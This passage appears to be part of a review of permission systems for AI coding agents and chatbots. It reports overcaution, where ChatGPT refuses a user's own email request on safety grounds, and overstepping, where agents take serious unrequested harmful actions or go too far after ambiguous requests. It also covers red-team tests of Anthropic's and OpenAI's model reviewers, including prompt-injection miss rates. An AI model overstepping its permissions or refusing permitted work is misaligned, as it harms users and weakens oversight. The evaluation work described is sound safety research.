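Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to find weaknesses in the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. The 7% figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. But the reviewer also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Apollo kept hidden, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

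Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the same models had an average failure rate of only 0.09% with permission checks turned off, which is less than one expected successful attack in 720 attempts.

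The results for Codex are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so the reviewer and the sandbox together seem to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These results may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published them.

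AmPermBench is a benchmark from outside the two companies that tests automated permission systems. According to Yan, the systems tested missed some cases in which an agent went too far after a deliberately ambiguous request.

Tests of this kind don't measure how much harm occurs in normal use. The main evidence on that is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm was rarer in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

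Users chose their own mode, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The published rates also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have been harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse overall.

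The comparison could also make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic says auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, and a longer session has more chances to include a harmful action. Some manual sessions may have run under broad "allow" rules, so the user might never have seen the harmful command. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but randomly assigning users to a mode would give much stronger evidence.

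Anthropic also cites Gusto, a business software company, as evidence that the reviewer is useful. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one block. False alarms could account for that figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 such calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Constant prompts or hidden review

Michael and Roesner criticise commercial agents for making users either answer frequent prompts or leave decisions to a model whose reasoning they can't see and whose behaviour they can't always control. They base this on their survey of 21 proposals and their tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

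ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Codex let users turn model review on or off, but only for all tools at once. The Claude chatbot was the most troubling case, because users could avoid the hidden check that let it create an email draft under "Needs approval" only by withdrawing its access to the tool. The researchers reproduced this behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

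Refusal can also frustrate users. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email worded like a prompt injection, it refused on safety grounds, even though they had made the request themselves.

The criticism applies less well to Claude Code and Codex than to the Claude chatbot. Users of both coding agents can turn model review off, read its rules and see which actions it denied. File reads, project edits and calls covered by standing rules normally don't reach the reviewer, although Michael and Roesner write that auto mode uses a model to decide approvals for all actions. Their point about predictability is stronger, because a user can read a rule against "destructive" actions and still not know whether the reviewer will apply it to a particular command.

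Research systems don't yet offer a ready alternative. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals for three qualities: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that always produces the same result in the same situation. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did. In the desktop agent Claude Cowork, however, users couldn't withdraw a folder permission from an old session within the app.

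A defender of model review can reply that prompts only appear to give users control. Anthropic argues much the same, citing users' high approval rate and its experiment with paid testers. Michael and Roesner partly agree, since they also caution that frequent prompts lead people to ignore warnings and grant too much.

The reply is a convincing argument against asking about everything, but it doesn't justify hiding the alternative. Someone who pays little attention to prompts can still have good reason to know when a model is deciding for them, and to forbid certain actions outright. "Deny" rules and editable plans give users some control without a prompt for every action.

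### Comparing permission designs in simulation

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built software for testing permission designs under the same conditions. They created six permission assistants that gave the user different roles, and tried them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. No design performed best everywhere. Input from the user could greatly strengthen privacy and security, while help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. The results also depended on whether the simulated users behaved realistically, for example by becoming tired of requests.

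One of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. Yan's participants mostly avoided committing to broad rules, and the Janus result suggests they had some reason to avoid them.

Brigham and colleagues give an example of what a user can contribute. An agent that manages someone's email receives a request for the details of a family reunion, and the user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it still lacks that information. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the command itself was dangerous, so the reviewer could recognise the danger without private knowledge.

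Janus simulated its users, so its results can't show how often real people would answer such a question correctly or how quickly they would tire of being asked.
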